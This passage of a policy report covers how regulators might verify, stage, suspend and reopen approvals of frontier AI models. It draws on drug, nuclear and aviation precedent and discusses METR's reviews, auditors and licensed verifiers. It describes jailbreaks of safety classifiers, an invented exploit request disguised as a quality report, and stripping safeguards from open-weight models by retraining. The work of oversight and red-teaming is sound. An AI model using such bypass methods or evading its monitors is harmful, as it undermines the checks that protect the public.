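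The reviewers read an internal version of the report. It included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public could therefore have read all the public evidence and still been too confident in the monitoring.

Jurkovic and his co-authors describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on the internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments. Still, a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may soften a criticism without being asked. An official should give less weight to a favourable review written on those terms.

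Anthropic offered better terms in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving METR staff access like that of employees, and was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, but Anthropic could still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

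On 5 November, METR published the first results of its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or roughly half of one person's working year, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens from the company.

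Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is legitimate, and METR could at least tell readers what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers had to take METR's main conclusions largely on trust. A certifying official shouldn't have to do the same, because the government can read confidential evidence without publishing it.

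SE Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can act as a check at all, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a company would generally have to step aside from auditing it.

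Critics are right that METR lacks authority. Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave, whereas a nuclear plant can't send its resident inspectors home. The criticism of METR's independence is weaker, because METR has repeatedly disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found in a review that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Close friends can still influence which questions a reviewer thinks to ask, and this influence is hard to see in a published report.

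METR's reviews covered misaligned models and automated research. They did not test whether a criminal could get past Fable 5's classifiers, so an official could not use them as the independent check for a finding about misuse.

### The auditors due by 31 December

The six companies that signed the White House accord in September have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They agreed on the date with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the promises are voluntary and that there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

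By the end of December, the companies must also form internal safety teams and announce a plan for technical controls, but they have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for those controls in place. For the first month, an auditor may therefore have only the company's plan to audit against.

Each company also hires its own auditor, as the factories did in Gujarat. The audits still have some value, because a large accounting or security firm has a reputation to protect, and an outsider with access to the logs might have spotted an eleven-month classifier gap. But the accord has no published rules on who may serve as an auditor or who must see a bad report, so officials can't assume that a clean report is reliable.

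California has taken a related approach since 2025. Under its frontier AI law, SB 53, companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies can verify the companies' claims. Singer, Bateman and colleagues support the law in *Trust but Verify* (2026) but say the state must strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

### Licensed verifiers or government evaluators

The FRONTIER Act would license private auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the official in charge could license an IVO only if they found it independent of the AI industry.

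The IVO would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have to disclose any important limits on that access. It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time. This improves on METR's October terms, because the developer would be unable to edit the report before officials read it. If the IVO decided that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer held, it would have seven days to file a new report.

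The official would have to revoke an IVO's licence if:

- its plan for assessing models was materially misleading, or it departed seriously from the plan;
- a change compromised its independence;
- its methods became obsolete;
- it failed to meet its other duties under the act; or
- models it had verified fell short of the required standard.

The last ground would not apply if the IVO showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer then failed to make. This exception is well designed because it gives the IVO a strong reason to put its doubts in writing.

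The bill is weaker on financial independence. Each developer would hire its own IVO, and the bill leaves the rules on IVO funding and conflicts of interest to later regulations. It does set such rules for a separate annual audit of whether developers follow their own safety policies, where payment can't depend on the results and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need an IVO, so each verifier would have few possible clients and a strong incentive to keep the ones it had.

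Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer pays an IVO $20 million a year, and that an honest, harsh report carries a 30% chance of losing the contract. The expected cost of that report is $6 million. A lenient report carries a 2% chance that officials will discover the problem and revoke the IVO's licence, which is worth $100 million, so its expected cost is $2 million. If officials rechecked enough work to raise the chance of discovery to 20%, the lenient report's expected cost would rise to $20 million, and the honest report would cost the IVO less.

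The bill would let officials order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. They should select some of the reports for reassessment at random, as the Gujarat researchers did, because an IVO can often predict which of its reports will look suspicious.

The bill would also protect IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where someone proves wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms would accept the work, because a single attack could cause more damage than the firm is worth. But this protection removes one of an auditor's usual reasons to be careful, which makes rechecking more important.

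The SAFE AI Act would instead rely on government evaluators inside AI companies, much like the NRC's resident inspectors. A developer could not choose these evaluators or threaten to replace them. They could have examined the unreleased OpenAI prototype that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They might also notice late changes to safeguards that nobody thought to report.

People qualified to check the evidence are hard to find. An engineer who leaves a developer for a government job might have to give up most of their salary and sell their shares. Existing law helps a little by letting some federal officials postpone capital gains tax when they have to sell. Mahmood proposes a special hiring authority for AI experts and a part-time reserve. The reserve would bring in skills quickly, but its members should not evaluate an employer, an investor's company or a direct competitor.

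The government could combine public and private testing. Licensed IVOs, which can pay more and develop competing methods, could do most of the testing, while a smaller group of government evaluators could work inside the companies, repeat a sample of the tests and lead the work on new capabilities. This would resemble the FAA's system after the 2020 reforms, except that the people doing delegated work would not be on the developer's payroll.

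### What an official should require

The checker should have access to the exact system that customers will use, the logs of every red-team attempt, and a list of all tests, including failed and abandoned ones. The developer's staff should be able to speak to the checker without a manager present. The developer should report any change to the safeguards before it takes effect, or within a day for an emergency fix. If the developer refuses a request, the checker should record the refusal in the report, and the official should treat the missing evidence as unfavourable unless there is a good explanation. Developers may ask to keep secrets out of the public version of the report, but the official needs the full version.

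Nobody on the team should own shares in the developer, have worked there in the past two years, or have a close personal relationship with anyone whose work they are checking. The official should rotate teams, perhaps every five years, since reactor inspectors already have a standard limit of seven. Government testers should sign and file their results before political appointees see them, and anyone who disagrees should add a separate statement instead of changing the original.

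The regulator could test how well a team finds jailbreaks by giving it a practice system with planted weaknesses, which would be better evidence of competence than reputation or degrees. Suppose the regulator plants ten weaknesses, and the team finds eight of them plus four that nobody planted. If the two kinds are equally hard to find, the team also found about 80% of the unplanted ones. There were then probably about five of those (4/0.8), and the team missed one. The real miss rate may be higher, because weaknesses that nobody knows about tend to be harder to find. Even so, finding only two of the ten planted weaknesses would show that a team is not good enough at this work.

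Developers should pay a fixed fee into a fund that the regulator controls, and the regulator should assign the checker. Drug companies and reactor owners already pay fees to the agencies that review them. The regulator should repeat a random share of the tests, starting at 20%, the share used in Gujarat, and give more work to accurate checkers. A developer could object to a checker for reasons such as a conflict of interest, but should have no say in choosing the replacement.

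## Authorising access in stages

An official with a trustworthy report on a model's safeguards still has to decide who may use the model and for what. Approving "the model" would often be ambiguous. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the public Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as were Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Approving a use and its users

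OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how three versions of GPT-5.5 responded when asked for help with a published software flaw. The default version refused to write an exploit. The version for verified defenders wrote one, but would not use it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for specialists such as people who test systems by attacking them, built the attack and broke into a test service. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, without making it much more capable. An official could therefore rely on similar capability tests for all three versions, but would need much better evidence about the users of GPT-5.5-Cyber.

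A developer can also limit the tasks that users can give a model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers could run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. Customers get only certain outputs, such as a vulnerability or a patch, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*. People who can't give the model free-form instructions have fewer ways to jailbreak it, so an official could approve this product on less evidence than direct access would require. A criminal might still use the product to scan stolen code.

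The evidence required should grow with the number of users and the weakness of the identity checks. A simple product shows why:

expected successful misusers = people seeking access × share who are malicious × share of those who pass the identity checks × chance of beating the safeguards

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10,000 people apply for access to a restricted version, one in 10,000 is malicious, and the checks miss 10% of malicious applicants. The expected number of successful misusers is then at most 0.1, even if the safeguards stop nobody. A public release to 10 million people without identity checks would reach 1,000 malicious users, and the safeguards would have to stop all but one in 10,000 malicious users to keep the expected number at 0.1. By the rule of three, an official could be 95% confident of that only if 30,000 testers tried to defeat the safeguards and all failed.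 Anthropic's public demonstration in 2025 had 339 entrants. The case for a public release therefore has to rely on monitoring and on withholding the most dangerous functions, as well as on testing.

Access that is hard to recall carries more risk because harm continues until somebody stops it. A leak that leads to one serious misuse a month should result in about 0.1 cases if the developer closes it in three days, and three cases if the developer takes three months.

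### Drugs: early approval and restricted use

A trial of whether a cancer drug prolongs life can take years, but scans may show within months whether tumours are shrinking. Under accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992 during the AIDS crisis, the agency can approve a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate, a measurement such as tumour size that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or feel better, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if they don't. The FDA approved the leukaemia drug Gleevec this way in 2001, based on blood and bone marrow tests, and later results confirmed its benefit.

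Companies have less reason to finish confirmatory trials quickly once they can sell the drug. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had incomplete confirmatory trials, and that 35 of those 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Congress responded that December by letting the FDA require a company to have the trial under way before approval.

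The hours a red team needs to find a jailbreak are a surrogate for how well a model's safeguards will hold against real attackers. An official could accept that surrogate for a limited release and require confirmation from actual use. The confirmation should come from measures that don't require waiting for an attack, such as how quickly the developer notices a government red team posing as ordinary customers. The official should also set a date on which access lapses if the developer hasn't produced this evidence.

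The FDA can also restrict who handles a drug. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around 1960, but it also treats a blood cancer and a painful complication of leprosy. The FDA approved it in 1998 with strict controls on distribution. Only certified doctors and pharmacies may supply it, women who could become pregnant must take pregnancy tests, and each prescription covers at most 28 days. The drug still causes birth defects, so its approval depends on these controls. Since 2007 the FDA has had explicit power to require such a programme, called a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS).

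Such controls can fail if nobody checks them. The FDA required a REMS for fast-acting fentanyl products, which can kill patients without a tolerance to opioids. *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy for Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl Products* (Rollman and colleagues, 2019) found from insurance claims that between 35% and 55% of the patients who received these products lacked that tolerance.

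### Reactors: criteria fixed before construction

A company that wants to build a reactor can apply for a combined licence, which covers construction and operation. The licence lists inspections, tests and analyses, each with acceptance criteria that the finished plant must meet. By law, these criteria must be "necessary and sufficient" to give reasonable assurance that the company has built the plant, and will run it, according to the licence and the rules. Before the plant can operate, the NRC must find under 10 CFR 52.103(g) that the plant meets all the criteria.

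The NRC issued the licence for Vogtle 3, in Georgia, in 2012. The owner's operating company, Southern Nuclear, notified the NRC as it completed each item, and NRC staff reviewed the notices and inspected the related work. In February 2022, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2022) warned that it might reopen an item if new information suggested that its earlier conclusion was wrong. The staff made the final finding on 3 August 2022, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc.; Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* (2022) cites a public document explaining its basis. Vogtle 3 was the first reactor to reach this stage of the combined licence process, according to *NRC Authorizes Vogtle Unit 3 Fuel Loading and Operation* (2022).

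When an AI regulator authorises a limited preview, it could publish the results that the developer must achieve before general release. The developer would know what to build, and officials could not invent a new requirement for a company they disliked. The regulator would need an exception for new dangers, because somebody may discover an attack after the requirements are published.

An AI developer should have to keep meeting the acceptance criteria after the government finds its safeguards adequate, because a safeguard such as a classifier can change every week. Nuclear licensing does not require this. In *Finding That All Acceptance Criteria Are Met*, the letter announcing the finding, Bowman (2022) told Southern Nuclear that the criteria "no longer constitute regulatory requirements". That makes sense for a wall that has already been built and measured, since the rest of the licence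 still governs the plant.

### From vetted defenders to the public

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 with 11 named partners, including Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations. The organisations used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic was by then adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

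This stage provided good evidence about what the model could do on real software. It also showed that defenders now struggled to verify and patch flaws as fast as they were found. An official could use that to decide how long defenders need before the public gets access. But Glasswing provided almost no evidence about whether classifiers would stop criminals, since its partners had no need to get past any.

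On 2 June Anthropic wrote that general access to Mythos-level capabilities would require highly robust safeguards that it had "yet to develop". It launched Fable 5 a week later. The statement and the launch are compatible if Fable's classifiers withheld those capabilities from the public instead of separating good uses from bad. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), an Anthropic product manager said that the company was being deliberately conservative and would turn away some legitimate security work. Published criteria for leaving the Glasswing stage would have made clear how the launch fit the earlier statement.

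The next stage is wider access for people whose identity and work the developer has checked. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) become stricter as the permitted work becomes more dangerous:

| Tier | Permitted work | What applicants must show | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Identity, a description of their work, basic account security | No default limit | Two days |
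| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and writing exploits | Also proof of a genuine testing team or business, and background checks | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Also authority to test such systems, and a need that the lower tier can't meet | Up to 25 | None; reviewed with the US government |

Anthropic enforces some of these conditions automatically. If an organisation using its developer console exceeds its limit on users, all the organisation's workspaces lose the special access until it complies. But organisations only attest that they have the required security controls. Anthropic also moved existing Glasswing members into the top tier without a new approval for current models, so an official would want to confirm that organisations admitted in a hurry in April meet the rules written in October.

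This stage can show how well identity checks work if somebody tests them. In 2007, GAO investigators invented a company and applied to the NRC for a licence to buy radioactive material. The NRC issued the licence 28 days later. An AI regulator could similarly submit fake applications and require the developer to reject, say, 95% of them before admitting more users.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company introduced 30-day data retention with Fable 5 so that its monitoring could connect events across sessions and accounts. After banks and other regulated customers objected, Anthropic designed an alternative in which these customers store the logs. Automated systems still search for misuse, but they send warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

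That arrangement protects confidential data and should work well against a thief who has stolen an employee's password. It works badly if the attacker is the customer or the employee who receives the warning. OpenAI has tested a different compromise, in which it receives a narrowly defined safety signal and the customer keeps its zero-retention terms, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). For the riskiest functions, an official should require that serious warnings reach someone outside the customer's organisation. The developer should also report how many users, warnings and confirmed cases it had, because ten cases among 200 users is a far higher rate than ten among a million.

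A limited preview then tests the public version with ordinary customers. It can reveal false alarms that a red team would never trigger, but a quiet preview is weak evidence of security. GPT-5.6's lasted 12 days. If serious misuse would come to light about once a month, at random, there would be a 67% chance of seeing none in 12 days. Sensible attackers would also wait for the general release, when it is easier to hide among millions of users. The criteria for general release should therefore depend mostly on deliberate tests during the preview. For example, the regulator might require that:

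- surprise red teams with ordinary accounts find no serious jailbreak within the hours set by the threat description;
- the developer detects and cuts off most of those teams within a day;
- it fixes a reported jailbreak, and related versions of it, within an agreed time; and
- the classifiers block no more than a set share of harmless requests in any one profession.

### Who gets in first

Staged access gives some organisations an advantage over others. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. A security firm that gets the best model early can find flaws its rivals miss and sell that advantage. If the government chooses who gets access, officials could also favour a political party. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which officials, acting under secret rules, make one party's committee a "trusted partner" before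 an election and refuse the other. Agencies could also favour themselves, for instance if an intelligence service used its early access to find flaws for its own operations and did not report them.

Still, some organisations have to get access first, and there are good reasons to start with the operators of critical systems. Anthropic estimates that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Most of those people benefit from better security even if they never use the model. But Anthropic also expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need such tools, and its roughly 200 partners were at most about one in a thousand of those. A rural hospital is less likely than a bank to have the staff to apply. The June executive order directs the government's cybersecurity agency to widen access to AI-enabled defences for operators of critical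 systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*.

A company can use a safety restriction against its competitors, as some drug companies have done. Makers of generic drugs need samples of the original to prove that their versions are equivalent, and some brand-name companies cited REMS restrictions as a reason not to sell them any. In 2019 Congress let generic makers sue for the samples. An AI developer could similarly use its vetting rules to deny access to a security firm whose products compete with its own.

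The regulator should publish the entry criteria and apply the same deadlines to everyone. If more organisations qualify than the developer can safely supervise, the regulator could admit the most critical first and choose among the rest at random. Random selection is hard to influence by lobbying, and it would let researchers measure whether early access improves security by comparing the organisations that got access with similar ones that did not.

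### When the weights are public

Publishing the weights would solve the problem of favouritism, because everyone could have the model. It would also let a hospital run the model without sending patient records to anyone, and let independent researchers examine it in ways that a hosted service doesn't allow. But publication is irreversible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

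Users of an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards unobserved. A finding for such a model therefore needs evidence either that the model lacks the dangerous capability, even after skilled people have modified it, or that removing its safeguards would take more resources than the specified attackers have.

The evidence for the second claim is poor. Casper and colleagues report that the best methods for making trained models resist modification survive only a few hundred steps of retraining when outside teams attack them. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, far less than the $50,000 available to the illustrative biological attacker described earlier.

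Keeping dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an experiment in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as defences added after training did. But Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that successful filtering cannot certify such resistance, and their tests suggest that much of the apparent advantage came from something else. A filtered model can also answer dangerous questions if a user gives it the relevant scientific papers. Filtering is harder in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge.

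For now, an official should assume that a capable attacker can remove any safeguard from a model whose weights are published, and should base the finding on what the modified model can do. Before release, a red team would retrain the model to be as harmful as possible, using the budget and tools in the threat description, and measure the uplift. Developers rarely publish the results of such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported them before release.

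The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion and recommends treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. It is a joint project of the Chinese developer Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, so the recommendation is not simply a demand from opponents of open weights.

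Z.ai tried staged access in August with GLM-5.3. The company reported in the model card that the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected, more than doubling its predecessor's results on exploitation benchmarks. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A Concordia researcher quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* believed that no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

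The delay gave defenders a head start, but probably a small one. Z.ai listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, and Glasswing's experience suggests that volunteers would struggle to fix that many in two weeks. The delay also could not make the published safeguards harder to remove.

American officials can't block a Chinese company from releasing a model, and each release changes the baseline for judging American models. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai published in June, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model released in February. Such weights count as already available to attackers, so an American open-weight model that adds nothing to what attackers can do with them could pass. A model that would add material uplift should stay on a hosted service, where its developer can still cut off access.

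## When to suspend or revoke an authorisation

A developer that hosts its own model can cut off access within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but someone has to decide when it should. A suspension cuts off access temporarily while officials investigate or the developer fixes the problem. Revocation ends the authorisation, so the developer has to apply again.

American drug law separates suspension from revocation. The FDA must normally offer a company a hearing before withdrawing a drug's approval. But if the health secretary finds an "imminent hazard to the public health", the secretary can suspend the approval at once and offer the hearing afterwards. Joseph Califano did this in 1977 with phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood.

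### Why suspension needs less evidence

An official must be confident that a model's safeguards work before approving it, so doubt that undermines that confidence is enough to suspend it.

Let *q* be the probability that the safeguards have failed. Let *H* be the expected harm if they have failed and the model stays online during an investigation, and *S* the cost of taking the model offline if they have not. The official should suspend when *q* × *H* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *S*, which means when

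*q* > *S* / (*S* + *H*)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an investigation will take two weeks. If a new jailbreak has defeated the safeguards, leaving the model online for that time would cause an expected $1 billion in harm. If it has not, suspending the model would cost users $150 million. Suspension is then the better choice when the probability that the safeguards have failed is above $150 million / $1.15 billion, or about 13%. An official who is 80% sure that the safeguards still work should therefore suspend the model, because the remaining 20% chance of failure is above that threshold.

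Mistakenly revoking an authorisation does more harm than mistakenly suspending it, because users lose the model permanently. Suppose losing a model with sound safeguards would cost users $3 billion, and leaving one with failed safeguards online until its successor arrives would cause $2 billion of harm. The official should then revoke only if the chance that the safeguards have failed is above 60%.

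An official who suspends models at a 13% chance of failure will usually suspend sound ones. These mistakes are easier to accept if suspensions cost little. Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. If every developer had to keep an approved older model ready to take over, two weeks without the new one might cost users only $30 million, and the threshold for suspension would fall to about 3%.

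### What happened when officials waited for proof

In 2001 workers at the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the reactor vessel's lid. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the most vulnerable plants to check their tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down by 31 December, but the agency didn't issue it and instead agreed with FirstEnergy on a shutdown date of 16 February 2002. In March, workers found severe corrosion in the Davis-Besse reactor's lid.

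The NRC's inspector general concluded that December that the agency seemed to have informally set an "unreasonably high burden of requiring absolute proof of a safety problem". The NRC should have asked whether it still had reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. The inspector general also found that the agency had made its decision in large part to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown.

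The NRC's leaders disputed these findings, with some justification. The draft order concerned cracks, the agency did not know about the corrosion, and its staff had calculated that the risk of running the reactor for a few more weeks was small. But FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted in 2006 that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about earlier inspections, and it agreed to pay $28 million. Requiring regulators to prove danger before they can act gives companies a reason to keep safety problems from them.

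The FAA had more warning about the 737 MAX. After the first crash, in October 2018, it ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. That December it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service, and the estimate assumed a future fleet of about 4,800, so the FAA could reasonably think that another crash in the next few months was unlikely. But the analysis also assumed that 99 of every 100 crews would respond correctly, and the first crash had already raised doubts about how pilots would react. The second crash happened on 10 March 2019, less than five months after the first.

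China grounded the MAX the next day, and European regulators followed a day later. On 12 March the FAA still said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. It grounded the MAX on 13 March, after satellite data and wreckage suggested the two crashes were similar. The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020, once Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and the agency had set new pilot training requirements.

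The FAA acted faster in January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day, before anyone had established the cause, it grounded only the aircraft with the same kind of panel, about 171 of them. Airlines knew that each aircraft could return to service once it passed an FAA-approved inspection, and the first ones were carrying passengers again within three weeks.

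### Makena and the cost of slow revocation

The FDA granted accelerated approval in 2011 to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. In the original trial, 37% of the women who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those who received a placebo.

The confirmatory trial enrolled about 1,700 women. Its results in 2019 showed that 11.0% of those on Makena and 11.5% of those on a placebo had given birth before 35 weeks, and that the babies in the Makena group were no healthier. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval in October 2020, but the hearing did not take place until October 2022. The agency withdrew the drug in April 2023, four years after the failed trial.

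Makena's manufacturer argued that most women in the second trial lived outside the United States and had a lower risk of premature birth, so the drug might still help patients in the United States. That was worth investigating, particularly because those patients had no other approved drug for preventing premature birth. But the company had little reason to hurry, because it could keep selling Makena during the dispute.

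AI developers would have even less reason to hurry, because at OpenAI's recent pace a company could replace its model about ten times in four years. If a developer fails a test that was a condition of its authorisation, access to the model should automatically shrink to vetted users while the developer and the government argue. This would give the developer a strong incentive to produce better evidence quickly.

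### How a low threshold invites abuse

AISI's record suggests that skilled testers can jailbreak almost any model. If any jailbreak were enough for a suspension, officials could suspend almost any developer they chose at any time. Companies could also exploit the rule by searching a competitor's new model for jailbreaks and reporting them to the White House. Amazon, whose report led to the June directive, invests in Anthropic but also develops its own models. There is no public evidence that Amazon acted to hurt a competitor, but another company might do so.

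Intelligence about an attack may be fragmentary at first, and waiting for a full investigation could be disastrous. Weak evidence should therefore be enough to justify a suspension, but only a short and narrow one. A credible report of a bypass might allow officials to block the affected function for 72 hours. If government testers reproduce the bypass and find material uplift, the suspension could last 14 days. To continue it beyond that, officials would have to find that the safeguards no longer meet the standard.

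Fable 5 was offline for 18 days, so under these limits the government would have needed all three levels of evidence. Officials should also try any reported technique on comparable models. If it works just as well on a competitor's model and gives the same uplift, both companies should face the same restriction.

### Which changes should reopen a finding

A finding can also become outdated when the developer changes the product. Regulators don't review every change in advance, because doing so would lead companies to delay useful repairs.

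The FDA sorts changes by their possible effect on a drug. Before a company sells a drug made with a major manufacturing change, it must request and receive approval through a "supplement" to its original application. For some moderate changes, it must notify the agency 30 days before selling the changed drug, and it can report minor changes once a year. It can also strengthen a safety warning on the label immediately, while the FDA reviews the new wording.

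Reactor owners have more freedom. Under 10 CFR 50.59, an owner can change a plant without prior approval if the change does not alter the licence's technical specifications and meets none of eight criteria. The criteria include a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident and the possibility of a new type of accident. The owner decides whether a change meets these conditions and reports its changes at least every two years.

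That arrangement depends on the owner recognising which changes matter. Southern California Edison installed new steam generators at its San Onofre plant largely under this rule. In January 2012, after about a year of operation, a tube in one of them leaked. Inspections found unexpected wear in many other tubes, and the plant never ran again. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had missed an opportunity to question Edison's reasoning for making the change without full approval.

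Under 14 CFR 21.101, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to a certified aircraft design must generally meet the latest rules. A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification are no longer valid. But the manufacturer can use older rules for parts that the change doesn't affect, or where meeting the new ones would be impractical. Boeing could therefore certify the MAX as a change to a design that the FAA had first approved in 1967.

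The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model "is deployed" that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are releasing the weights, letting users retrain the model in a new way and adding a feature. The developer would have to publish a new report before or when it makes the change. An official could order the largest developers to undergo an extra assessment, but nobody would have to approve the change.

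The definition of a reportable change is partly circular, because to know whether it must report a change, a developer has to decide whether that change needs a risk assessment. Regulators would have 180 days to write clearer criteria. They should specify that loosening a classifier is a reportable change, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards.

The FDA's rule on label warnings suggests a sensible approach for AI, which is to let developers tighten safeguards immediately but require more evidence before they loosen them:

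| Change | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Patching a jailbreak or making a classifier stricter | Make the change at once, report it within a day and rerun the standard tests |
| Letting a classifier allow more requests of a kind already covered by the finding | Repeat the affected red-team tests and give the regulator seven days' notice |
| Removing a layer of safeguards, admitting a new class of users, or adding tools such as internet access | Obtain a new finding for the affected uses |
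| Releasing a more capable version or publishing the weights | Obtain a new finding for the whole model |

Anthropic's August update to Fable 5's biology classifier would fall in the second row if the finding already covered everyday health questions. Letting Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities would probably fall in the third row, because the earlier safeguards had restricted that function.

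The official should compare each updated version with the one assessed in the original finding, since a developer could otherwise loosen the safeguards a great deal through a series of small updates. The finding should also list the assumptions it relies on, such as "attackers cannot open more than 50 accounts". If an assumption proves false, the official should reopen the finding even if the developer has changed nothing.

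### Scoring a jailbreak

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic acknowledged that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with other companies that could help to provide one. The scale scores a jailbreak on what an attacker gains (capability gain and breadth) and how soon that could cause real harm (ease of weaponisation and discoverability).

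An invented example shows how such a score can change. Suppose a researcher gets a model to write working exploits for one manufacturer's water-pump controllers by disguising the request as a quality-control report. The method works in six of 20 attempts, while the best freely available tool succeeds in one of 20. Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 4, under a scoring rule invented for this example:

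| Criterion | Reported privately | After someone posts it online |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 |
| Breadth | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 2 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 1 | 4 |
| (Gain + breadth) × (ease + discoverability) | 12 | 24 |

Suppose the regulator requires a repair within 72 hours for scores above 10 and suspends the affected function for scores above 20. It would require only a repair after the private report, but would suspend the function after the online post. If an open-weight model could later write the same exploits just as reliably, the capability gain, and therefore the score, would fall to zero.

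The example also shows a weakness in the criteria. The jailbreak scores only 1 for breadth because it works on one product, yet thousands of towns might use that product to supply their water. Anthropic's draft scale allows reviewers to raise the score, and they should do so when a product might be this widely used.

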